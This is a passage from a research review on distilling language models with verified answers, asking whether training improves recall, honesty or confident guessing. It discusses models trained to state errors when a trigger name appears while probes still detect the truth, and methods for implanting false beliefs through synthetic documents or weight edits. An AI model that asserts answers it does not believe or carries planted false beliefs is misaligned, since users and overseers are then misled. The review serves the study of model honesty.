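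To study why reasoning helps, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions from three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. With reasoning on, the models found the correct answer to more questions, in some cases nearly twice as many. Most of the questions ask for a single fact, so there was little to work out step by step.

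Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy was 26.2% on one set and 55.4% on the other, compared with 20.6% and 45.7% without reasoning. Related facts also helped. The model named the wrong tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but the right one when the researchers gave it facts about the other kings from its own reasoning, after removing any statement that gave away the answer.

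This kind of recall can also produce false facts. On one set, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. The difference shrank but did not disappear when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

Gekhman and colleagues show that a wrong answer given without reasoning is weak evidence that a model lacks the fact. They don't estimate what share of errors comes from failed recall, and their method could not easily do so, because an answer missing from all 100 samples may be stored but inaccessible.

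### Whether the improvement reaches new questions

Thinking adds computation to every answer, which distillation is supposed to avoid. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could improve recall in models that answer without thinking first. They removed any test question about a fact that appeared in training, so any improvement had to come from knowledge the model already had or from better guessing.

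They compared several ways of using the same correct answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement learning, it samples several answers to each question and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The table shows accuracy on the test questions, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

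| Training | TriviaQA (%) | Natural Questions (%) | PopQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 59.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy by about 10 points on average, and supervised fine-tuning improved it by fewer than 3. Fine-tuning did almost as well only on PopQA, which repeats a small number of question types, so a student may learn which answers are common for each type without recalling anything new. No method helped much on a fourth set, SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4% to 5%.

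Yang and colleagues measured prior knowledge by sampling 128 answers to each question before training. On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning corrected about 52% of wrong answers when the right one had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6% to 13% when it had never appeared. They conclude that training mainly makes existing knowledge easier to produce. But they used no probe, and an answer that appears a few times in 128 attempts could just as easily be a guess as a belief.

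Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a model that reasons before it answers. Reinforcement learning on TriviaQA raised the share of responses containing the correct answer from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone left the model at about 26% on TriviaQA, well below the 45.2% that the original model scored with reasoning switched off. The scoring differed slightly between these two figures, but probably not enough to explain the drop. Ma and Hewitt measured only whether answers were correct.

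Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B on facts it had probably never seen, then tested it on facts that were common in a large body of training text but that it had failed to recall. The test facts also involved different kinds of relation from the training facts. Accuracy rose from 0% to 0.96% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.1% after reinforcement learning.

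Most of the difference came from repeatedly training the model on its own new answers. One round of fine-tuning on its own correct answers reached 2.40%, but repeating the process with new answers reached 9.62%, almost as high as reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues also repeated the process but found a much larger remaining gap with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much the student gains from having its wrong answers penalized. The test may also understate how much fine-tuning can help with answers the student knows but does not say, since the training facts were unfamiliar, and *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on known and on unknown facts gives different accuracy.

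Zhang and colleagues also compared the activations of trained models with those of the original Qwen2.5-32B. Training changed how the models represented questions more than how they represented statements of the answers. This fits the idea that recall can improve while stored facts stay much the same, but similar activations don't show that a model treats a statement as true.

These results weaken the third step of the argument for ordinary distillation. Verified answers seem to bring out existing knowledge on new questions mainly when the developer uses them to grade the student's own attempts. Having the student copy them brings out much less. On-policy distillation also trains on the student's attempts, so it might do better than copying, but none of these three studies tested it.

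### Whether statements move closer to beliefs

More correct answers show that a model's statements have moved closer to its beliefs only if the researcher also measures those beliefs. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) comes closest to doing this. It applies a probe to successive public versions of OLMo-2-7B and compares the probe's results with the model's output. After supervised fine-tuning, recall failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 cases, and the correlation between the probe's rankings and the model's own rose from 0.367 to 0.667.

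This is what we would expect if training taught the model to say more of what it represents. But the task involved information in the prompt rather than facts from memory, and the fine-tuning data were not verified answers. The probe's accuracy also rose from 78.7% to 95.3%, so the representation may have changed too. In another model, recall fell from 59% to 51% during reinforcement learning on code, while the probe's accuracy showed no clear trend. Training can therefore also widen the gap between what a probe can detect in a model and what the model outputs.

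Earlier work on factuality has mostly measured correctness. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) introduced factuality tuning, which scores a model's responses for accuracy and trains it to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The scores come either from a reference source or from the model's own confidence. Factuality tuning reduced the error rate of Llama models' claims by more than half in biographies and by 20% to 30% in answers to medical questions.

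The version based on confidence needs no external source of truth. If a model becomes more accurate by favouring claims it is already confident in, it must have had some information about which claims were true. But the reported outcome is the error rate, which a model can also lower by leaving out doubtful claims.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) addresses omission by rewarding detail and relevance as well as accuracy. Its reinforcement learning reduced the rate of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points and increased detail by more than 20%. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* uses true/false labels to swap the preference order in training pairs where raters preferred the less factual response. Both methods reward correctness without checking what the model believes.

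*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to rewarding honesty. It trains a model to include facts that the original model gave a high probability and to avoid going beyond them. Because it measures knowledge by answer probabilities, it has the weaknesses of that measure, including the risk that a model is confident in a common myth.

### Whether saying more of what it knows makes a student more honest

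Suppose a porter read this morning that the York train leaves from platform 4 but misremembers it as 7. He tells a traveller 7 and believes it. Calderon and colleagues compare failed recall in models to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when a person has the information but can't produce it. Neither the porter nor that person is insincere. A better memory would improve the porter's directions, but it wouldn't make him less willing to mislead someone he dislikes.

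As with Gemma's answer about the Volvo bus, whether the improvement counts as honesty depends on which measure of belief we trust. If we trust a probe, training makes the student more honest by bringing its statements in line with its beliefs. The student was already honest if we go by its neutral answers instead, and training corrects a false belief.

Recall and measured honesty can move in opposite directions on a test such as MASK. For example, a student that consistently recalls the answers to 50 of 100 questions and contradicts 40% of them under pressure tells 20 lies. If training raises its recall to 70 questions and it still contradicts 40% of the answers it recalls, it tells 28 lies. Its honesty score falls from 80% to 72%, even though it says more of what it knows when it isn't under pressure and is no more likely to contradict an answer it recalls.

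The inference is stronger for agreement with the user. If a student represents a sum as wrong but accepts it anyway, training it to reject the sum changes how it treats its own beliefs when a user disagrees. A developer could test this by training a student on plain verified answers and then having users assert wrong answers to new questions. To separate sincerity from recall, the developer would count only questions the student could already answer. If the student then accepted a smaller share of the wrong answers, that would suggest training had done more than improve its recall.

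One reply is that the listener gains the same thing either way. The traveller wants to reach the right platform, and it makes no difference to her whether the porter used to forget it or lie about it. Because his answer now comes from what he has stored, he can also correctly answer related questions, such as whether she needs to cross the bridge. By contrast, a student that has learned a verified answer it disbelieves may still base its follow-up answers on the old belief.

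The reply is convincing for plain questions, which the recall studies test. It is weaker when someone gives the student a reason to mislead, such as instructions to promote a product. A better memory lets the student give the right answer in that situation, but doesn't make it more likely to do so.

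## Answers the student does not know

Better recall can't help with a fact the student never stored. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that small students have many such gaps. A verified answer wouldn't contradict any belief the student holds about these facts, so training might simply give it a true belief. But training might also teach it to answer confidently when it knows nothing, and that habit would affect answers nobody has checked.

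### Imitating a teacher that knows more

The argument for expecting this habit treats fine-tuning as behaviour cloning, in which a system learns to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. The system copies the demonstrator's actions without acquiring the knowledge behind them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed the problem in his 2023 talk "RL and Truthfulness". According to The Decoder, he described one type of hallucination as "pattern completion behavior", in which a model fails to express its uncertainty. He argued that training a model on correct answers outside its knowledge teaches it to make answers up.

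Suppose the conductor's orchestra has appointed a successor. The teacher's search finds the name, and the teacher states it without hesitation. The student knows only that three people often conducted the orchestra as guests. Let *x* be a reply and *h* the information that the teacher has and the student lacks. On questions of this kind, the student's expected loss is lowest when the probability it gives each reply is

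$$P(x) = \sum_{h} P(x \mid h)\, P(h)$$

Here *P*(*h*) is the probability the student assigns to each search result *h*, and *P*(*x* | *h*) is the probability that the teacher replies *x* given that result. Computing this sum is called marginalising over *h*.

| Search result (*h*) | *P*(*h*) | Teacher replies "Okafor" | Teacher replies "Lindqvist" | Teacher replies "Moreau" | Teacher replies "I don't know" |
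|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lindqvist | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moreau | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Student's *P*(*x*)** | | **0.5** | **0.3** | **0.2** | **0** |

The probability of "Okafor" is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.5. "I don't know" gets zero because the teacher never says it, whatever the search finds. Sampling a reply from the bottom row is like picking a search result at random and answering as if the student had read it. The student sounds just like the teacher, which is nearly always right, but if the student's probabilities are well calibrated, it names the right person only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time.

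The same reasoning applies to a teacher that sometimes admits ignorance. If its search fails on 4 questions in 100 and nothing in the questions shows which ones, the student will say "I don't know" about 4 times in 100, even if it lacks the answer to 40. Conversely, if a human reviewer expresses doubt about something the student knows well, the student learns to hedge unnecessarily. A well-informed, resource-intensive teacher is less likely to cause this.

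The formula doesn't hold for long on the training questions, because the student can lower its loss further by memorising each answer. It describes how the student answers similar questions that it hasn't trained on. On those questions, the student's uncertainty remains in its token probabilities, so a researcher who samples many replies can see it, but a user who reads one reply can't. When the student says "Okafor succeeded her", it is asserting something it doesn't believe, even if the statement happens to be true. A student with these probabilities could honestly say "possibly Okafor", but no training example rewards that answer.

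### What learning new facts costs

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how a model changes as it learns facts it didn't know. They first tested PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on factual questions with short answers. They asked each question with ten prompts, each containing four worked examples, and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled answers for each prompt. They used these answers to sort the facts into four categories.

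| Category | Model's answers before training | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is right with every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only a sampled answer is ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
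| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

On the last question, the model's answers placed Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, so it probably had no belief about the answer. But the unknown category also includes any question to which the model gave the same wrong answer every time, and on those it may have disbelieved the right answer.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that weren't in any set. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate development set usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and only a few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, leaving out the unknown facts made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50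 passes the model had learned everything in the set, and the unknown facts had clearly lowered its accuracy on the test questions.

The relationship was close to linear. With *N* training facts, of which the model had so far learned *N*<sub>k</sub> known and *N*<sub>u</sub> unknown ones, its test accuracy in per cent was roughly

$$36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_k}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_u}{N}$$

This equation accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half the facts in a set are known, it predicts 40.6% accuracy for a model that has learned only those, and 36.4% for one that has also learned the unknown half. On question types absent from training, the effects were smaller (+3.2 and −3.0), but the equation fit even better.

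The damage is easier to see when each training set contains only one category. The table gives accuracy at the best stopping point and after 50 passes.

| Training facts | All test questions (%) | Highly known test questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |

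Prolonged training on unknown facts lowered the model's accuracy by 40 points on facts it had reliably answered correctly before. Accuracy on other unknown facts barely improved, reaching only 3.2%.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping training early or removing the unknown facts. Neither helps a developer who distills to give the student new knowledge. A student whose training stops at the best point has learned to answer questions in the right format but not most of the new answers.

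These results are consistent with the behaviour-cloning argument but don't establish it. Accuracy could drop either because the model has started guessing or because it has lost facts. The argument is also mainly about questions the model never knew the answer to. Accuracy on those was close to zero throughout, so it is little help in detecting a change in how confidently the model answered them.

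### Where the guesses come from

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked directly at answers to questions a model knows little about. Their hypothesis is that fine-tuning teaches a model a "blind guess" for such questions. If the model has no useful information about a group of training questions, it can still lower its loss by learning which replies are common in that group. The best blind guess is the single set of probabilities that minimises the total loss:

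$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the target for unfamiliar question *i*. In supervised fine-tuning, the solution is the frequency of each reply among the unfamiliar examples. This is the formula for *P*(*x*) applied to a student that knows nothing about the particular question.

One experiment used Llama 2 7B and two alternative training sets of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters. In the second, this was true only of familiar questions, while the correct answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On those unfamiliar questions, a model that gives each letter 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives B and C 50% each has a loss of 0.69, so training favors the shift to B and C even though the model has learned nothing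 about the questions.

On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C. This is some of the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can produce answers without beliefs, because no belief about an unfamiliar question would favour B and C over A and D.

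On trivia questions with free-form answers, a model always trained on the true answer, the setup closest to distillation on verified answers, gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, gave that reply instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but they were assigned to questions at random, and its use of the phrase did not depend on how familiar a question was. The models' behavior on unfamiliar questions therefore depended on which questions were paired with which answers in training.

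Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. They added a fifth option, declining to answer, to four-option multiple-choice questions, and gave a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among the four answers earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when declining also earned −3, and declined when doing so earned 0. Imitating verified answers resembles the case where declining earned −3, since the student never trains on a refusal.

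In the multiple-choice result, the model picks letters, which it can do without representing anything about the subject. A wrong name in a free answer could also come from a false belief or a half-remembered fact. Still, the trivia results agree with the multiple-choice results, and one mechanism explains both.

### Confidence about people the model has never read about

A student that marginalised perfectly would at least have well-calibrated token probabilities. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that real networks do worse. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a university and an employer, none of which could be worked out from the others. They tested the networks on new wordings, so that remembering a sentence was not enough.

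The networks first learned how common each attribute was in the population. Their performance then levelled off for a time nearly proportional to the number of people. They learned facts about individuals only after this plateau.

A network with no information about a person should give each university a probability equal to its share of the population. With ten equally common universities, that is 10% each, for a loss of 2.3. But as soon as the networks began to learn facts about the people in their training data, they also became overconfident about people who weren't in it. For example, a network might give 70% to one university and divide the remaining 30% evenly among the others. If that university is right one time in ten for people outside the training data, the network's average loss on them is about 3.1, compared with 2.3 for a network that has learned about no one.

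This happened even though every training sentence was true and there was no teacher's confident tone to imitate. The networks were less confident about people who weren't in their training data than about people who were, so their probabilities still partly reflected what they had learned. But a user who sees only one answer can't see that difference, because the networks state their most likely answer plainly in both cases.

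Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on new people. Accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the networks had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies did not prevent the initial fall but helped the networks recover. Fine-tuning on some of the original people caused no comparable damage. The researchers reproduced the main pattern in a much simpler network without attention layers (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens), which suggests that the new facts overwrote stored ones.

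### Interference between similar names

The errors that Gekhman and colleagues found may instead come from overwriting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses this explanation to directly challenge the behaviour-cloning account. It defines a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

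One study fine-tuned three models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on up to 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. It measured forgetting on other highly known facts that were kept out of training. In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high.

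They then tried to prevent the loss. In self-distillation, they trained the model on known facts for one pass and kept a frozen copy of it. The model went on to learn both kinds of fact with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct answers. The second, weighted by λ, grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy. Unlike the teacher in Shenfeld and colleagues' method, the frozen copy has no article or answer in its input. It serves only to keep the model close to how it behaved before.

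| Training of Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None in training | 95.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0 |
| Changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1 |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning | 91 |

Self-distillation reduced the fall in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to about 2, while the model still learned the new facts. Changing only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but mainly by preventing the model from learning new ones. When the model was trained on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation. Much of the 7.4-point fall undid an earlier gain, so accuracy ended only 2.6 points below where it had started.

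To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations:

- **Learned guessing:** the model clones the habit of always answering, so unknown facts should do similar harm whatever they are about.
- **Limited capacity:** new facts push out old ones, so harm should spread widely and grow with the number of new facts.
- **Interference:** new facts disturb stored facts about similar things, so harm should depend on similarity.

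Researchers taught a model which real countries a set of invented places belonged to, varying the number of new facts from a thousand to a million. In one condition, the places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both conditions. Its accuracy on held-out known facts fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by 0 to 4 points with any number of random identifiers.

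They also created names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like string with pieces of an identifier. They measured how similar the model's representations of the invented places were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Invented places | Average similarity to real cities | Fall on held-out known facts (points) |
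|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like strings | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The activations support the same explanation. During the first pass, the representations of held-out places moved by about 5% in every condition. This movement then grew to about 11% with ordinary fine-tuning on name-like places, but stayed near 5% with random identifiers and with self-distillation.

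Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has a key **k** (its internal representation), and each answer *y* has a direction **u**<sub>y</sub>. A stored fact links the two. When training teaches a new subject *n* with the answer *a*, the score of an answer *y* for an old subject *o* changes by approximately

$$\Delta s_y(o) \approx \eta \; \mathbf{u}_y \cdot (\mathbf{u}_a - \bar{\mathbf{u}}) \; \times \; (\mathbf{k}_n \cdot \mathbf{k}_o)$$

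where η is the learning rate and **ū** is the average answer direction under the model's current predictions. The first product is the push towards the new answer, and the second is the overlap between the two subjects, which determines how much of the push reaches the old one. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. If enough such lessons push "Greece" above "Italy", the model places Milan in Greece.

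The account is qualitative, and the measured similarities don't fit it very well. It predicts that forgetting rises with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. With the table's similarities, this product is about 200,000 for a million identifiers and 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. The table's similarities must therefore overstate the overlap, as the formula defines it, between random identifiers and real places. The experiments are better evidence for interference than the formula is.

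### Whether the student also learns to guess

The evidence for interference is strong for the errors that Kaplan and colleagues count, but they count only errors on questions that the model used to answer correctly. The behaviour-cloning argument is about questions to which the model never knew the answer. A student could keep every old fact and still have learned to name a successor for any conductor that a user mentions, whether or not it knows who the successor was. The study by Kaplan and colleagues doesn't show whether this happens.

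Random identifiers are also an unusual test of learned guessing, because a model that sees "Loc_" before every unfamiliar place could learn to name a country confidently for such strings and still answer as before for ordinary names. If so, guessing would also spread more when the invented names looked more like real ones. The change in the activations favours interference as the cause of forgetting, but guessing may have increased as well.

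Interference and learned guessing have different consequences for honesty. If interference has overwritten the fact about Milan, a student that places Milan in Greece may be sincerely wrong. If the fact survives but the student can no longer retrieve it, which Kaplan and colleagues consider possible, the student still knows the answer but no longer gives it. Learned guessing, unlike interference, teaches the student to answer without a belief, and it needn't lower accuracy on anything the student knew.

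An experiment in *Stick to What You Know* comes closer to testing for guessing because it counts refusals. The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B on different versions of a training set, varying the share of factual claims in the answers that the base model could already recall. Every version had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The researchers then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people.

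| Known share of factual claims in the training answers | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims in the biographies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1 |

With half the claims unknown, the model wrote about 201 people whom it would otherwise have declined to describe. Judging from the totals, unsupported claims rose from roughly 2,500 to 6,500. This is what we would expect if training a student on answers it doesn't know teaches it to answer regardless. Forgetting alone wouldn't obviously produce this result, since a model that loses facts but keeps its habits should refuse more often.

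The training answers also averaged fewer claims as the known share fell, dropping from 16.5 to 12.6, and the researchers tested only one model on one dataset. The refusals in the training set matter too, because when all the claims were known, the model could learn to answer questions within its knowledge and refuse the rest. Mixing in unknown claims made that distinction less clear. Verified question-and-answer pairs usually include no refusals, so training on them may not teach the distinction at all.

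### Confidence copied from the teacher

A student can also learn to state its teacher's confidence explicitly. In self-distillation of the kind Shenfeld and colleagues use, the teacher can reasonably be almost certain, because it has a correct solution or a similar aid that the student lacks. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to end each answer with a numerical confidence rating, then compared the ratings with the models' accuracy before and after training.

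| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 31.0 → 49.1 | 89.7 → 97.2 | 58.7 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7 → 67.6 | 97.1 → 99.6 | 32.4 → 32.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, science questions | 33.8 → 45.2 | 83.1 → 88.2 | 49.3 → 43.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 54.4 → 67.6 | 91.1 → 98.1 | 36.7 → 30.5 |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the students' confidence rose in every case, but their accuracy rose by more, so the gap between the two shrank. The paper concludes that distillation makes overconfidence worse, but it is more accurate to say that the students remained severely overconfident and moved closer to claiming certainty about everything.

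A listener deciding which answers to check needs the student's confidence to be higher when it is correct than when it is wrong. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the chance that a correct answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 39.6% to 8.5%. It also fell for Olmo on science questions but rose in the other two cases. The measure gives no credit for ties, so a student that assigns near-certainty to every answer scores close to zero.

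In another version of the training, the researchers kept the teacher's reasoning but replaced its confidence with the student's own success rate over several attempts. Qwen3-8B then answered 50.0% of science questions correctly, with an average confidence of 38.2%. The student's stated confidence therefore came largely from the number in its targets, and changing that number didn't make the student less accurate. This supports the behaviour-cloning argument, although the models were already very overconfident before distillation and the tasks depended on reasoning as well as recall.

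The teacher's confidence can also be misplaced. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, list overconfident hallucination among the ways distillation fails. They had students write several solutions to each question and tested whether the teacher's probabilities favoured a correct solution over a wrong one. On a set of difficult knowledge questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher favoured the wrong solution for 65.6% of the prompts. External verification protects a student from copying these wrong answers, but the student can still copy the teacher's certainty without having grounds for it.

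It is uncertain how widely these findings apply. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on systems that act over many steps, warns that a student may not inherit its teacher's calibration. A method fitted to the teacher will be too optimistic about the student in situations that only the teacher can handle. The survey also describes the transfer of calibration to smaller students as largely untested.

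### When an unknown answer becomes a belief

If the student does not know the verified answer to a training question, it has to learn that answer before it can believe it. When training stops at the point that gives the best accuracy on other questions, the student has learned few of these unknown answers. It may still be guessing on the rest, now in a format that makes its guesses look like verified answers.

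Whether the student can use a learned answer elsewhere depends a lot on how varied the training examples were. Zucchet and colleagues trained networks on biographies with varied phrasing, and the networks could then state the facts in wordings they had never seen. They cite earlier work in which networks without enough variation memorised the text instead. Repeating a single question-and-answer pair 50 times is much less likely to make the student store the fact in a form it can use elsewhere. Training on several questions that approach the conductor's successor from different directions, in different words, should work better. Even then, answering a reworded question is weaker evidence of belief than using the fact to infer something else. The invented biographies could not test that kind of inference, because they were designed so that no attribute followed from another.

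The share of unknown answers that become beliefs (*g* in the earlier formula) can therefore be high for facts that the student sees in many forms. The natural-disaster experiment also suggests this, since both trained students answered most of the indirect questions. When the student knew nothing about a question, nothing in its memory directly contradicts the answer. Learning these answers makes the student less reliable on other facts, particularly those about similar subjects, but self-distillation can prevent most of this harm.

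Training on verified answers teaches the student to write in their form, even on new questions where it does not know the answer. Suppose that users ask 100 such questions. Before training, the student declines 30, guesses at 70 and gets 14 right. After training on confident answers, it declines 5, guesses at 95 and gets 19 right. A benchmark that counts correct answers would record an improvement of 5 points. But the student would also be making 25 more assertions that don't reflect any belief it holds, and giving 20 more false answers.

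## Answers the student disbelieves

A student that has never heard of the conductor's successor has no belief that the verified name would replace, but it does believe the conductor is alive. Training it to answer that she died in March might change that belief, or might only teach it a new reply to the direct question. In the formula for the change in honest statements, *f* is the share of disbelieved answers that become beliefs.

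### Why most experiments train on falsehoods

To measure *f*, a researcher needs questions on which the model's belief contradicts the training target. The easiest way to get them is to write false targets for facts that nearly every model knows. A model that names Paris as the capital of France however the question is phrased almost certainly believes it, so training it to answer "Marseille" contradicts a known belief. Using true targets would require finding stable false beliefs, which is harder because many wrong answers are guesses. False targets also make the effects of training easier to identify. If the trained model tells a diplomat to go to Marseille to visit the French foreign ministry, it probably learned that from the training, whereas a model trained on a true answer may have partly known it already.

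Many of the findings from these experiments should also apply to true targets. The loss has no term for truth, so it works the same way whether the target or the old belief is false. A method that can make a model treat a falsehood as true can presumably also make it treat a truth it disbelieved as true.

The main difference is how well the target fits the model's other knowledge. *Knowledge editing* means changing a particular fact in a trained model. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model edited to say that Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*, a novel by Stephen King. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model described him as a biologist, and its answers about who wrote the book became confused. Other edited models gave the new answer, then contradicted it and returned to the old one. A true correction would conflict less with the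 model's other knowledge, so experiments with falsehoods may underestimate *f*.

That advantage depends on the neighbouring beliefs being true. Much of what the student knows about the conductor, such as her engagements and recording plans, dates from when she was alive and fits the old answer better. Selection can also reduce the advantage, because disbelieved questions are by definition those whose true answers the student finds unlikely, while researchers sometimes choose falsehoods because they are plausible.

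### A truth that survives behind trained errors

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can learn to state errors while retaining the correct answers. The models were fine-tuned on 12 kinds of yes-or-no task, one of which was judging whether a sum was correct. The training labels were right when the prompt contained the name Alice. If it contained the name Bob instead, the model had to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

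They then trained linear probes on prompts with Alice's name. The model answers these prompts correctly, so a probe could have learned to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model gives. On Bob's prompts, where the model's answer is wrong, probes on the middle layers usually still picked out the correct one.

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a true case above a false one. In the hardest test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best method scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe fitted to Bob's labels and 0.87 for one fitted to the truth on Alice's prompts. In later layers, some probes followed the model's output instead of the truth, so a researcher who looked only there might conclude that the model had changed its belief.

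The models in this experiment were more likely to retain the truth because they needed it to answer Alice's prompts during the same training. A distilled student has no such reason to keep an old belief. Also, in at least three of the tasks, the question is whether Bob *thinks* something, such as that a city has more than 30,000 people. A model that answers wrongly about the city may be correctly reporting Bob's opinion rather than contradicting its own belief.

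### How deep an implanted belief goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on one version of a fact, with no second context to preserve the old version. They wrote 24 false facts, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. They then compared three ways of implanting the fact in Llama 3.3 70B.

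The simplest method was prompting. A language model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers used the most effective one. They also split the description into single-sentence claims and implanted each one with AlphaEdit, an algorithm that directly changes the weights linking a subject to an answer. The last method was training on synthetic documents. A language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assumed the fact was true, and the researchers fine-tuned the target model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

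Slocum and colleagues call the property they measure belief depth, and they tested it in three ways:

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the fact when the question doesn't mention it. The tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** whether the model keeps the claim under challenge. One prompt told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to reason from common sense. In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns.
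- **Internal representation:** whether probes classify the claim as true.

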